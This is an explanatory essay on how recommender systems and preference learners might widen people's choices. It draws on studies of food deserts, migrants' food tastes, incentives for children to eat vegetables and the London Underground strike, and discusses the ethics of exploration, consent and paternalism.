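The Seattle navigators spent hours helping each family. When a supermarket opens in a poor neighbourhood, the people living nearby usually get access to it without that kind of help. Nobody assigns new shops at random, but researchers can treat an opening as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes some people's options and not others'.

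A food desert is an area where healthy food is scarce or expensive. Poorer Americans buy less healthy groceries than richer ones, and many public health researchers and politicians have blamed food deserts for this. Michelle Obama, as First Lady, argued that people already want to do the right thing and "just have to have access" to healthy food. Since 2011, the federal Healthy Food Financing Initiative has awarded nearly $200 million to organisations that try to provide that access. If the argument is right, poor families' shopping records are misleading in the same way as Ruth's, and a new shop should change what the families buy.

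### Thousands of new supermarkets

Allcott, Diamond and colleagues tested this in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (2019), using the shopping records of about 61,000 American households a year. The households belonged to a panel run by the research company Nielsen and scanned the barcodes of their groceries. Between 2004 and 2016, 6,721 new supermarkets opened in the United States, and the researchers knew the month and exact location of each opening.

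They scored each household's groceries with a version of the government's Healthy Eating Index, which adds points for foods such as fruit, vegetables and whole grains, and subtracts them for refined grains, salt, saturated fat and added sugar. After adjusting for age, household size and year, the richest quarter of households scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest quarter.

The researchers then compared each household's shopping before and after a supermarket opened within a ten-minute drive. They counted a zip code as a food desert if it had no large grocery store, supercentre or warehouse club.

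| Change after a supermarket opened nearby | All households | Poorest quarter | Food deserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grocery spending at the new shop's chain | +1.5 points | +2.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Share at all grocery stores, supercentres and clubs | +0.04 points | −0.03 points | −0.27 points |
| Healthiness of groceries, in standard deviations | +0.004 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

People used the new shops, but nearly all the money they spent there would otherwise have gone to other supermarkets. None of the changes in healthiness in the table is statistically significant. Shops that opened slightly further away, a 10 to 15 minute drive, had a significant effect in food deserts, but it was only 0.014 standard deviations, a fortieth of the gap in healthiness between rich and poor.

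Allcott and colleagues also calculated the most that a shortage of local supermarkets could explain. The richest quarter had an average of 2.47 supermarkets in their zip code and the poorest quarter 2.03, a difference of 0.44. At the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, one more supermarket would raise a poor household's score by about 0.02. The shortage therefore explains at most

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.44}{0.56} \approx 1.5\%$$

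of the gap.

The effect is so small because most people in food deserts were already shopping at supermarkets. Households in zip codes without one still bought 85 percent of their groceries from supermarkets, and people living in food deserts travelled an average of nearly seven miles per shopping trip. Americans make 90 percent of their shopping trips by car.

This is strong evidence that distance to a supermarket explains little of the difference in diet, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people get an option for the first time. Ruth couldn't buy fresh fish anywhere, whereas most people in food deserts could already buy vegetables and just had to drive further for them. The openings made shopping more convenient but hardly changed which foods people were exposed to. An average across all these households could also hide a larger effect on the few that previously couldn't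 reach a supermarket.

Most households scanned only packaged goods, so if someone like Ruth bought a piece of fish from a counter, it would not appear in the records. In a smaller group that also recorded loose food, about 60 percent of the calories from fruit and vegetables came from packaged products, and this share didn't vary significantly with income. The missing purchases are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between rich and poor, but the study could have missed a household that started buying loose vegetables at a new shop.

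### Moving to a healthier place

Where people live could affect their diet in other ways, such as through what their friends and neighbours eat. Allcott and colleagues therefore followed households through 20,031 moves between zip codes and 11,728 moves between counties, and estimated how much of the difference in diet between the old and new areas each household adopted.

When households moved, their own scores shifted by about 5 percent of the difference in average score between the old and new zip codes, or about 11 percent of the difference between counties. The areas where rich and poor households live differ in average score by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so location explains no more than about 3 percent of the gap between these households, even at the upper limits of the estimates. The true figure may be lower, because people who move to a healthier county often get a rise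 in income at the same time.

Most households stayed in the panel for only a few years, so the study can't rule out slower changes. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Stefan Hut that also found small effects soon after a move. In the long run, however, Hut found that movers' eating patterns matched local ones more closely.

### Dividing the gap into supply and demand

Allcott and colleagues next built a model to estimate what poor households would buy if they had the same prices and products as rich ones. It divides groceries into 45 groups, such as milk, bread and vegetables. The calories that income group $g$ buys from product group $j$ are

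$$Y_{gj} = \frac{\exp(\delta_{gj})}{p_{gj} - \sum_c \beta_{gc}\,a_{gjc} - \xi_g}$$

where $p$ is the price per calorie, $a$ is the amount of each nutrient $c$ per calorie, and $\beta$ is how much the income group would pay for a unit of that nutrient. The term $\xi$ covers qualities that the researchers couldn't measure, and $\delta$ is a general liking for that type of food. The bottom of the fraction is the price minus the value that people place on what the food contains. Suppose vegetables cost 3, and their nutrients are worth 1 to one household and 2 to another. If $\xi$ is zero and the households are otherwise alike, the second buys twice as much, because 3 − 2 is half of 3 − 1.

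To estimate how people respond to prices, the researchers needed price differences that local tastes hadn't caused. They used differences between supermarket chains. In their example, if one chain can supply pizza cheaply and another can do the same with apples, pizza will be relatively cheap in cities where the first chain has most of the shops. This works as long as chains don't have cost advantages in the foods their customers especially like.

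The researchers then used the model to simulate giving the poorest quarter the same prices and products as the richest quarter. Equalizing prices alone barely changed the gap in healthiness, and equalizing both prices and products shrank it by only about 10 percent. They attribute the remaining 90 percent to demand. In versions of the model that allowed for regional differences in taste, supply accounted for 7 to 12 percent of the gap.

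The poorest quarter would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories to move from groceries with the minimum health score to those with the maximum, while the richest quarter would pay $1.14. Education accounts for about 20 percent of the relationship between income and demand for healthy food, and nutrition knowledge for another 14 percent, but these are correlations and may not be causal.

"Demand" here is broader than taste. Each $\beta$ is how much a household likes a nutrient divided by how much an extra dollar matters to it, which gives a value in dollars. If two families like vegetables equally but one is short of money, the poorer family has a lower $\beta$. Some of the 90 percent may therefore reflect differences in income rather than taste. Income can't explain all of it, because the richest quarter would pay to avoid added sugar while the poorest would pay a tiny amount to get it, and dividing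 by the value of a dollar can't turn a like into a dislike.

The model also leaves out any product group from which a household bought nothing that year, because its equations don't apply to zero purchases. If fish were a group, Ruth's record would not affect the estimates for fish. This avoids treating her missing purchases as dislike, but the estimated taste for fish would come entirely from people who already buy it.

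### What a subsidy might do

Prices explain little of the difference in how healthy rich and poor households' groceries are, because both groups face similar relative prices for healthy food, but people would still respond if those prices changed. Allcott and colleagues simulated a discount for the poorest quarter that was larger for healthier foods and zero for foods of below-average healthiness. They estimate that using this discount to make the poorest quarter's groceries as healthy as the richest quarter's would cost $11 billion a year, or about $350 per household. The total equals 15 percent of the budget of SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor Americans buy food.

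A much smaller subsidy, costing $84 million a year, would have the same effect as opening one more supermarket within ten minutes of every household in the poorest quarter. This is a good argument against using new supermarkets to improve diets. The $11 billion estimate is less certain because it involves a far larger change than any in the data, and Allcott and colleagues treat it as a reason to run trials.

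The simulation also assumes that tastes stay fixed, so families buy healthier food during the discount and return to their old purchases as soon as it ends. If some families came to like the new food or learned to cook it, as happened with some of the subsidised products in Africa, the government could eventually spend less for the same result.

### Habits left over from scarcity

A family's current tastes may come from what its shops used to sell. The split between supply and demand can't show whether this is true, because the model counts any lasting effect of past scarcity as demand.

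Suppose a household's diet in year $t$ depends mostly on its diet the year before:

$$c_t = 0.1\,A_t + 0.9\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $c$ is the healthiness of the diet and $A$ is access to healthy food, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose rich households have always had full access, so their diet scores 1, while poor households have never had any, so theirs scores 0. If the poor households now get full access, their score rises to 0.1 in the first year. A researcher who looked only at that year would attribute 10 percent of the gap to supply and 90 percent to demand, even though past differences in supply caused the whole gap. The gap would close by 52 percent after seven years and by 90 percent after 22.

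The households that moved provide a partial check on this explanation. If diets adjusted as fast as in the example, movers would have closed 10 percent of the difference after one year, 19 percent after two and 27 percent after three. That rate looks too fast, because the estimate for moves between zip codes was 5 percent, with an upper limit of 10 percent. The estimate for moves between counties has an upper limit of 22 percent and is harder to reconcile with the zip code estimate. Either habits change more slowly than in the example, or past scarcity explains only part of present demand.

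A defender of Allcott and colleagues' conclusion can accept all of this and argue that a family that came to like sweet white bread when little else was affordable still likes it now. Opening a shop won't change that within the few years most policies are meant to cover. This is a fair point, and it fits the Beijing students who ignored foreign news when given only access to it. A preference learner built to predict next month's groceries should use the family's current tastes, wherever they came from.

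The same tastes are a poorer guide to what the family would choose after really trying something else. A healthier diet isn't necessarily the one a person prefers. Someone who has eaten every vegetable in the shop and still likes white bread best has a low health score but no undiscovered taste for those vegetables. A new shop can also benefit people who keep buying the same food, by giving them more variety and a shorter drive.

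### Tastes that migrants take with them

People who move provide better evidence on where tastes come from, because they have the same shops as their new neighbours but a different past. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) used the life histories of American shoppers to separate the effect of past experience from that of what local shops sell. They found that brand preferences form through experience, last a long time, and explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

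Some of these preferences shift quickly. When Allcott and colleagues applied their analysis of movers to Coke and Pepsi purchases, households' choices shifted by about 16 percent of the difference between their old and new counties, compared with 11 percent for healthy eating. Switching colas is easy, since both are usually on the same shelf and neither needs cooking.

Food habits can persist even when they reduce the calories people get. *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2016) used surveys of about 240,000 Indian households from 1983 and 1987–88. In about 6 percent of them, the husband or wife had moved from another state. The study compared these households with others in the same village or city block, which faced the same prices. With the same food budget, migrant households got 1.6 percent fewer calories per person because they kept buying the foods of their home state even where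 those foods were relatively expensive.

The loss was 7.2 percent among couples in which both spouses had moved to a place where their home state's usual foods provided fewer calories per rupee than the local diet, the group expected to lose the most. It was still 5.3 percent when Atkin looked only at undernourished households. Migrants compromised somewhat where their favourite foods were especially costly, which suggests that many knew they were giving up calories.

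Migrants may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so Atkin also compared women who moved to a village in another state when they married with women who moved to a village in the same state. The two groups looked very similar otherwise, and the calorie gap between them was about the same as in the main comparison.

Atkin then considered whether migrants didn't know about the local foods or how to cook them. If so, the gap should have faded with time and disappeared when someone in the household had grown up with those foods. He found no sign of either, though 41 percent of the migrant households had moved at least twenty years before. The gap was also larger when only the husband had migrated than when only the wife had. Women did most of the shopping and cooking, so a lack of knowledge would have produced the opposite result. Atkin attributes the difference to husbands having more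 say over what the family ate.

This is good evidence that many migrants had a real and lasting taste for the food of home. It also shows that adults can live beside an alternative for decades without their tastes changing much. Every market sold local food, the migrants' neighbours ate it, and in many households one spouse had grown up with it. A fish counter in Ruth's supermarket is weaker exposure than that. But the migrants already had favourite foods that competed with the local ones, whereas Ruth might happily add fish to what she eats now.

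Childhood seems to matter most in forming food preferences. In *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, Atkin (2013) argues that people come to prefer the foods they ate as children, usually ones that were cheap because they grew well nearby. A draft of the study, *Tastes and Nutrition*, gives the example of West Bengal, a state well suited to growing rice, where households would have got 23 percent more calories if they had divided their spending on rice and wheat as households in Rajasthan did. More than half of West Bengal's children were underweight at about that time. According to an early version of Atkin's paper, the calorie gap between migrants and locals disappears only two generations after the move.

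So past supply can shape tastes, as critics of the supply and demand split suspect, but new supply can still fail to change them within a person's lifetime. Atkin told MIT News that food programmes should take account of what people like to eat, citing programmes that sent yellow maize to parts of Africa where people prefer white. This is sensible advice for feeding people now, but a system that followed it for decades would keep supplying each region's children with the same foods, which would help reproduce existing tastes.

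### Paying children to eat vegetables

If tastes form in childhood, tasting programmes for children should have a better chance of changing them. But access alone doesn't seem to be enough. From autumn 2012, every American child who took a school lunch also had to take a serving of fruit or vegetables, and children threw a lot of it away.

In *Habit formation in children*, Loewenstein, Price and Volpp (2016) tested whether a small reward would help get children to eat fruit and vegetables. At 40 primary schools in Utah, children got a token worth 25 cents each day they ate at least one serving of either at lunch. Researchers stood by the bins and recorded what each child had eaten. Twenty-two randomly chosen schools ran the scheme for three weeks and the other 18 for five weeks.

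Before the scheme, 39 percent of children ate a serving on an average day, and the tokens doubled that share. Two months after the tokens stopped, consumption was still 21 percent above its starting level in the three-week schools and 44 percent above it in the five-week schools, with about 48 and 54 percent of children, respectively, eating a serving each day.

The longer scheme cost at most $6.25 per child in tokens, which is little for such a large change. But every school had the scheme, so something else could have raised consumption during those months. Loewenstein and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the scheme at different times in different schools. They also note that in two earlier studies with comparison groups, children who got no reward ate slightly less healthily over time. The difference between the three-week and five-week schemes is more reliable, because schools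 were randomly assigned to them.

The larger effect of the longer scheme could reflect taste discovery as well as taste formation, although Loewenstein and colleagues' reasoning favours formation. Discovery can also be gradual, since a child who gets carrots one day and pears the next needs many lunches to try each food several times. Two more weeks would help with discovery as well as with habit.

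Other school trials had mixed results. Just and Price found that incentives raised the share of children eating fruit or vegetables by 80 percent. They paid for only five days, spread over two or three weeks, and the effect was gone four weeks after the payments ended. Michèle Belot and colleagues gave children stickers and small gifts for four weeks and found little sign of a change six months later. John List and Anya Samek offered children from poorer families a prize for choosing dried fruit over a biscuit, and the effect outlasted the prizes, especially when the children had also heard a message about health.

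A two-month follow-up is short compared with the decades over which the Indian migrants kept their tastes. The Utah researchers also couldn't see what children ate at home. A child may eat an apple at school because it is on her tray and her friends are eating theirs, and she might not choose one at home.

### A strike on the London Underground

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 forced many commuters to find another way to work for two days, whereas a new supermarket or a free token leaves people's old options in place. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used the strike in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* to test whether commuters had already found the route that suited them best. If they had, they should all have gone back to it when the trains returned.

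The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. In a 2015 draft of the study, the researchers used electronic travel card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning and travelled on at least one strike day. They defined a person's usual journey as the pair of stations that person had used most often before the strike, then compared commuters who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who didn't.

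After the strike, the commuters who had departed from their usual journey were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make that journey. Among people who had used the same two stations every morning before the strike, about 5 percent more of those forced to change seem to have switched permanently. These commuters could have tried the new route on any earlier morning.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers identify the people who had to experiment. Commuters who changed their journeys during the strike may be more flexible anyway. When the researchers looked at whether a commuter's usual first or last station had closed, which the commuter couldn't control, the effect was only 0.9 points. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison group includes people who had to change routes when a station in the middle of their journey closed. The records also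 end on 14 February, only six working days after the strike finished, so changes described as "for good" were observed for little more than a week.

Poor information seems to explain part of the result. The Underground map shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. Commuters who started from areas where the map is more distorted were generally more likely to change their station after the strike. Weaker evidence suggests that people on slow lines were also more likely to change.

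The commuters seem to have learned about routes rather than changed their tastes. They presumably wanted a quick and comfortable journey all along, and two days is a short time to form a new habit. A preference learner that had observed someone taking the same train for years would have been right about her goals but wrong to infer that she had compared the alternatives. It might have kept recommending that train even though she would have switched after trying another route for one morning.

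Commuters who had to experiment saved an average of about 20 seconds on each later journey, counting those who went back to their old route. Larcom and colleagues estimate that this saving would be worth about £380 per person if it lasted four years. Not experimenting earlier would therefore make sense only if commuters would pay more than £380 to avoid trying a new route for one day. The estimate is generous because it values the time saved at about £34 an hour, but even a tenth of it is a lot to give up to avoid one unfamiliar journey. In the published study, Larcom and colleagues also conclude that the effort of searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

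During the strike, the same commuters' journeys took an average of four and a half minutes longer. Saving 20 seconds a journey afterwards, they would make up two days of delays in about 27 working days. But the 20 seconds is an average, and most of the savings probably went to the roughly one commuter in twenty who found a better route. The others were delayed and then went back to their old routes.

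## Who bears the costs of exploration, and when it is paternalistic

When a preference learner explores, someone has to put up with the suggestions that don't work out, as most of the London commuters put up with their detours. How much that matters depends on how bad the consequences are for that person and whether they agreed to the risk.

### How much exploration people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked more than 600 people to pick a film from an invented streaming service. A panel showed five recommended films at a time, based on the ones each person had shortlisted. The researchers replaced zero to five of these with random films, depending on the group.

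Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* reports that people didn't find the recommendations significantly less relevant or helpful when they included one or two random films. With more, their ratings dropped sharply, and they clicked on and shortlisted fewer of the recommended films. Too much exploration can therefore defeat its own purpose, because people who stop responding give the system less to learn from. A system that chose unfamiliar films more carefully could probably explore more before people minded.

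These people could skip the random films and still had three or four good suggestions. But if the grocery delivery service sends Ruth one dinner each Friday, a trial dinner is the only one she gets from the service that evening.

Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested whether it helps to tell users about exploration. Ninety-four people each chose a film twice, once with each version of a recommender. In one version, unlabelled random films made up 40 percent of the recommendations. In the other, the random films appeared in a separate panel labelled "Random movies". People averaged 1.71 interactions with random films in the labelled version and 0.97 in the unlabelled one. They also trusted the labelled version more and were more satisfied with it, and they used the ordinary recommendations equally in both versions.

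If the panels were the same size, the labelled version showed a quarter more random films, which would explain only part of a 76 percent increase. The satisfaction results are weaker evidence because Kim excluded anyone who gave their chosen film a low rating, and these may have been the people whose search went worst.

Both studies measured reactions within minutes, so they can't show how people feel after months of exploration. Ayiku and colleagues note that tests of recommenders leave this kind of cost largely unmeasured.

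### What a failed trial costs

The harm from a failed trial ranges from a few seconds wasted on a bad film suggestion to a harvest lost on an unfamiliar seed. A trial can also do harm without any loss of time or money. If a voucher lets Ruth discover that she loves fish and then runs out, she may want fish every week and be unable to afford it. She had no such wish before the trial, so she can end up worse off than if she had disliked the fish.

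Some suggestions are also dangerous to receive. A suggested film about a gay couple may appear on a screen that a teenager shares with hostile parents, and a job advertisement may start a row between a woman and a husband who forbids her to work. Ignoring the suggestion doesn't help once a relative has seen it. A record that someone opened a banned newspaper could put them at risk for years.

The same failed trial also costs a poor household more. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the money left after rent and other necessities, so that each extra unit matters less to people who have more. Ruth has 10 left this week, and a richer neighbour has 100. Each buys a box of fish for 6 and throws it away. Their losses are

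$$\text{Ruth: } \ln\frac{10}{4} \approx 0.92 \qquad\qquad \text{Neighbour: } \ln\frac{100}{94} \approx 0.06$$

The failure hurts Ruth about fifteen times as much as her neighbour, although a bandit algorithm that counted only the wasted boxes would record the same regret for both women. Ruth also can't afford another box this week, so she may judge the food on one box, which is weak evidence, and give up on something she would have come to like. Her neighbour can buy several more before deciding.

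Exploration can make this inequality worse. UCB and Thompson sampling favour options whose value is uncertain, and a learner's uncertainty, if represented correctly, will be especially high for people with narrow records. If the designer ignores the cost of failure, many of the risky trials may go to the people who can least afford them. Counting Ruth's failures fifteen times as heavily would protect her money, but the learner would then hardly ever offer her fish. Paying for the box protects her money while still allowing her record to broaden.

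People who don't get to try a new option can also be harmed. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes experiments in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen households. Some people in the control groups thought this was unfair, and the article reports emerging evidence that dividing people this way can cause resentment, lower wellbeing and even conflict. Still, when a charity can afford vouchers for only half of a village, a lottery may be fairer than letting an official choose.

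### Trials without consent

Medical researchers normally need patients' consent before giving them an experimental treatment, but online platforms constantly test changes on their users, often relying for consent on terms of service that few people read. For a study published in 2014, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from people's feeds for a week to see whether this affected the mood of their own posts. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had not asked users for permission.

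*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies three principles to systems that run experiments automatically: protect users' autonomy, minimise the risk to them, and distribute that risk fairly. Even if the average risk is low, it isn't distributed fairly when a few people bear all of it, as one user in 400 could in the example of the two bridges.

Bird and colleagues also suggest that some common safeguards may be hard to apply to these systems. Consent is probably harder to obtain than for an ordinary A/B test, where a reviewer can inspect both versions in advance and the test has an end date. A bandit chooses each trial in response to earlier results and never completely stops exploring, so nobody can tell users exactly what they would be agreeing to.

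Meyer (2015) argues that testing an option without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing it untested on everyone based on intuition. The education company Pearson, for example, faced criticism for randomly varying whether its software showed students encouraging messages. Probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had shown the messages to everyone, but in the test, students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

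*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies that looked for this reaction among 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, people rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 on average and putting them on posters 4.35, but they rated a random test of the two 2.74. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's reasons, 18 percent of those who judged a test complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who judged a single policy, although the description of the single policy didn't mention consent either.

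Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dessert with just one of these ingredients is unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that gives each person one of the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60 percent. They reanalysed seven of the scenarios and estimated that people rated the tests no lower, on average, than whichever policy they liked less.

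That estimate had to combine ratings from different people because each participant had judged only one choice. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, therefore asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test still scored lower on average than people's less-liked policy. About 24 percent of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. Overall, 44 percent ranked the test as the worst choice, but 37 percent ranked it as the best.

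Researchers still disagree about how general this aversion is. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 people and concludes that the original results don't extend to other settings. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the one direct replication did find the aversion, and that the other six changed too many details to show what made the difference.

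In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed clinicians and the public during the Covid pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 percent of participants rated a randomised trial below both of the options it compared. The aversion was weakest for new Covid drugs and vaccines. People may accept a test more readily when it is obvious that nobody yet knows which option is better, which is a reason to tell users when a preference learner's suggestions are guesses.

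Even if Meyer is right about these cases, her argument covers only exploration in which neither option is known to be worse. When the delivery service first sends Ruth fish, it expects her to enjoy the dinner less than chicken and hopes to make up the loss later. If it knows she is moving away too soon for that, it expects only other customers to benefit from her loss, and it has a much stronger duty to ask her first.

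A survey in *Subjects and Scholars Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* found that, for some designs, up to half of the participants would rather not be included in an experiment without their consent. Participants were more accepting of deceptive research when it had a clear public benefit.

### Who decides which tastes are too narrow

Using Ruth to learn what other customers like may be unfair, but it isn't paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. The service would be paternalistic if it kept sending Ruth fish because its designers thought she ought to like it.

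Critics of option expansion worry that designers will judge which tastes are deficient by the standard of their own. The programme in Baltimore moved families from the city to the suburbs, but hardly anyone proposes subsidised trials of city life for people who have known only suburbs. Designers also decide which options count as wider. In MMR, for example, they have to choose how to measure similarity. Baked hake is very different from roast chicken if the measure groups dinners by main ingredient, but nearly the same if it groups them by cooking method, in which case lentil soup is the bigger change.

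Defenders answer that narrow recommendations steer people too. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender broke EU law. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when users repeatedly watch or like videos about weight loss, for instance, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. TikTok disputes the findings.

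If the Commission is right, a feed that only follows past behaviour can still steer people in directions they didn't choose. This weakens the case for treating "more of the same" as neutral. But even if designers can't avoid influencing people, they still need a reason to prefer one influence to another.

The economist Robert Sugden tries to avoid judging preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that real preferences are often unstable, and that economists should ask whether people have more opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, rather than what they would want if they reasoned perfectly. By this standard, a fish counter in Ruth's town is an improvement even if she never uses it, and the Beijing students benefited from free access itself, although hardly any of them read blocked news.

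Sugden's approach suits shops and laws better than recommendations. A shop can add hake to its catalogue without removing anything, but a recommendation page with five slots can show hake only by leaving out another dinner. Someone has to choose which five dinners to show, and they can't do that by counting opportunities alone.

Khader, the philosopher who warned outsiders against mistaking practical obstacles for states of mind, is more willing to question what deprived people say they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she examines preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably change after reflection and in better conditions. An outsider who suspects such a preference should discuss it with the person, who may have good reasons for it. For example, a mother who eats less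 than her children may be making the best of too little food, not acting on a belief that she deserves less.

On this view, Ruth's lack of interest in fish gives nobody a reason to intervene, because people can flourish without fish. If she were going hungry, there would be a reason. Khader's approach therefore protects people from designers who would impose their own tastes. But it takes time, because it requires a real conversation. The Seattle navigators had about six hours with each family, while most recommenders have little more than clicks to go on.

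In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (2018), Natali Helberger, Kari Karppinen and Lucia D'Acunto link diverse exposure to democracy, which needs citizens to encounter views other than their own. Diverse exposure is then a public good, whether or not the user enjoys it, because everyone benefits from better-informed voters. The kind of variety required depends on one's idea of democracy. People who think democracy depends on reasoned debate will want opposing arguments in the feed, while people who see it mainly as a contest for power will want more from groups that others ignore.

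This argument isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't depend on knowing what is good for the reader. The argument is that she should give up some of what she wants for the benefit of others, and it is far more convincing for news than for dinners. A platform that explores for this reason learns about her preferences only if it records how she responds.

A practical way to tell exploration from paternalism is to look at how the learner responds to a refusal. Thompson sampling offers Ruth fish less often each time she dislikes it, so her reactions determine what she is offered next. A service that responded to each refusal by offering more fish, expecting her to get used to it, would be forming a taste it had picked for her. The learner should still ask why she refused, since she may only have been short of money that week.

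### What safeguards cost in learning

Most ways of protecting people from unwanted trials also remove some of the evidence that the trials were meant to provide.

| Safeguard | What the learner may lose |
|---|---|
| Asking people to opt in | Evidence about people who don't volunteer |
| Letting people set the amount of exploration | Evidence about people who choose little or none |
| Saying which suggestions are exploratory | Methods that rely on users not knowing |
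| Letting people undo a trial | Records of trials that went badly |
| Compensating people for trials | Evidence of what they would do without payment |
| Offering a feed without profiling | Trials aimed at the gaps in one person's record |

Opting in gives the clearest consent, but volunteers differ from other people. Suppose 1,000 customers have no fish in their records. Of the 200 who opt in, 60 percent turn out to like fish, and of the other 800, only 20 percent would. The service sees a success rate of 60 percent, although only 28 percent of all 1,000 customers would like fish, and 160 of those 280 never get any. The service could get some evidence about how the 800 differ by offering a free taste to a random sample of them, who could still say no.

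In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) proposed a setting that lets film viewers decide how much of a recommendation list comes from kinds of film they rarely watch. In a test with 300 simulated users, a language model read each user's film history and chose between a list with exploration and one without. For users with 50 films in their history, it chose the exploratory list 72.7 percent of the time when the lists had five films and 60.8 percent when they had ten. For users with only ten films in their history, the figures fell to 48.3 and 37.7 percent.

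The test provides little evidence about user control, because no real or simulated user adjusted the setting. Both lists also matched known tastes poorly. Even without exploration, at most 3 percent of the lists contained a film that the user had rated highly in the records held back for testing, compared with 65 to 80 percent for a standard method. A real version would also have difficulty with constrained users, because someone who has stopped wanting what she can't have is likely to turn exploration off. The service would then never learn whether she would have liked the alternatives.

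Disclosure seems to have a smaller downside. Kim's labels increased responses to random films, although some people may have responded out of curiosity about the label. But disclosure would rule out plans that rely on people not knowing their place in the queue.

An undo button would let Ruth remove a fish dinner from her profile, so that one bad meal didn't lead to weeks of fish dinners. But if ten people try the fish, four like it, and the other six delete the trial, a service that erases their responses completely will be left with a record of four successes in four trials. It could avoid this by removing the dinner from each person's profile but keeping an anonymous count of the results. An undo button also can't reverse effects outside the profile, such as a year spent in the city or a relative having seen what was on the screen.

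Compensation works best when it doesn't depend on whether people say they liked what they tried. If only people who say they disliked the fish get a refund, everyone has a reason to say they disliked it. Paying every participant the same amount avoids this, and paying in advance matters to someone with only 10 left for the week. As with any supported trial, the service still has to check what people buy after the payments end.

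The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of the biggest platforms avoid personalised recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (automatically analysing personal data to predict things like someone's interests). They could comply by ranking items by date or popularity.

Such a feed doesn't use Ruth's own record, so it can't repeat the gaps in that record, but it can still repeat the gaps in her town's record. If the feed shows the most popular dinners nearby, and none of her neighbours could buy fish either, she will see chicken again. It also can't detect that she has never tried fish and recommend some.

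The Act also requires these platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the findings against TikTok rest on these duties and have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. In July, the European Commission had announced a similar preliminary finding against Meta, partly because of its highly personalised recommenders (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. These duties may lead platforms to show less of the same harmful material, but they don't require them to find out what a user would like if she had the chance to try it.
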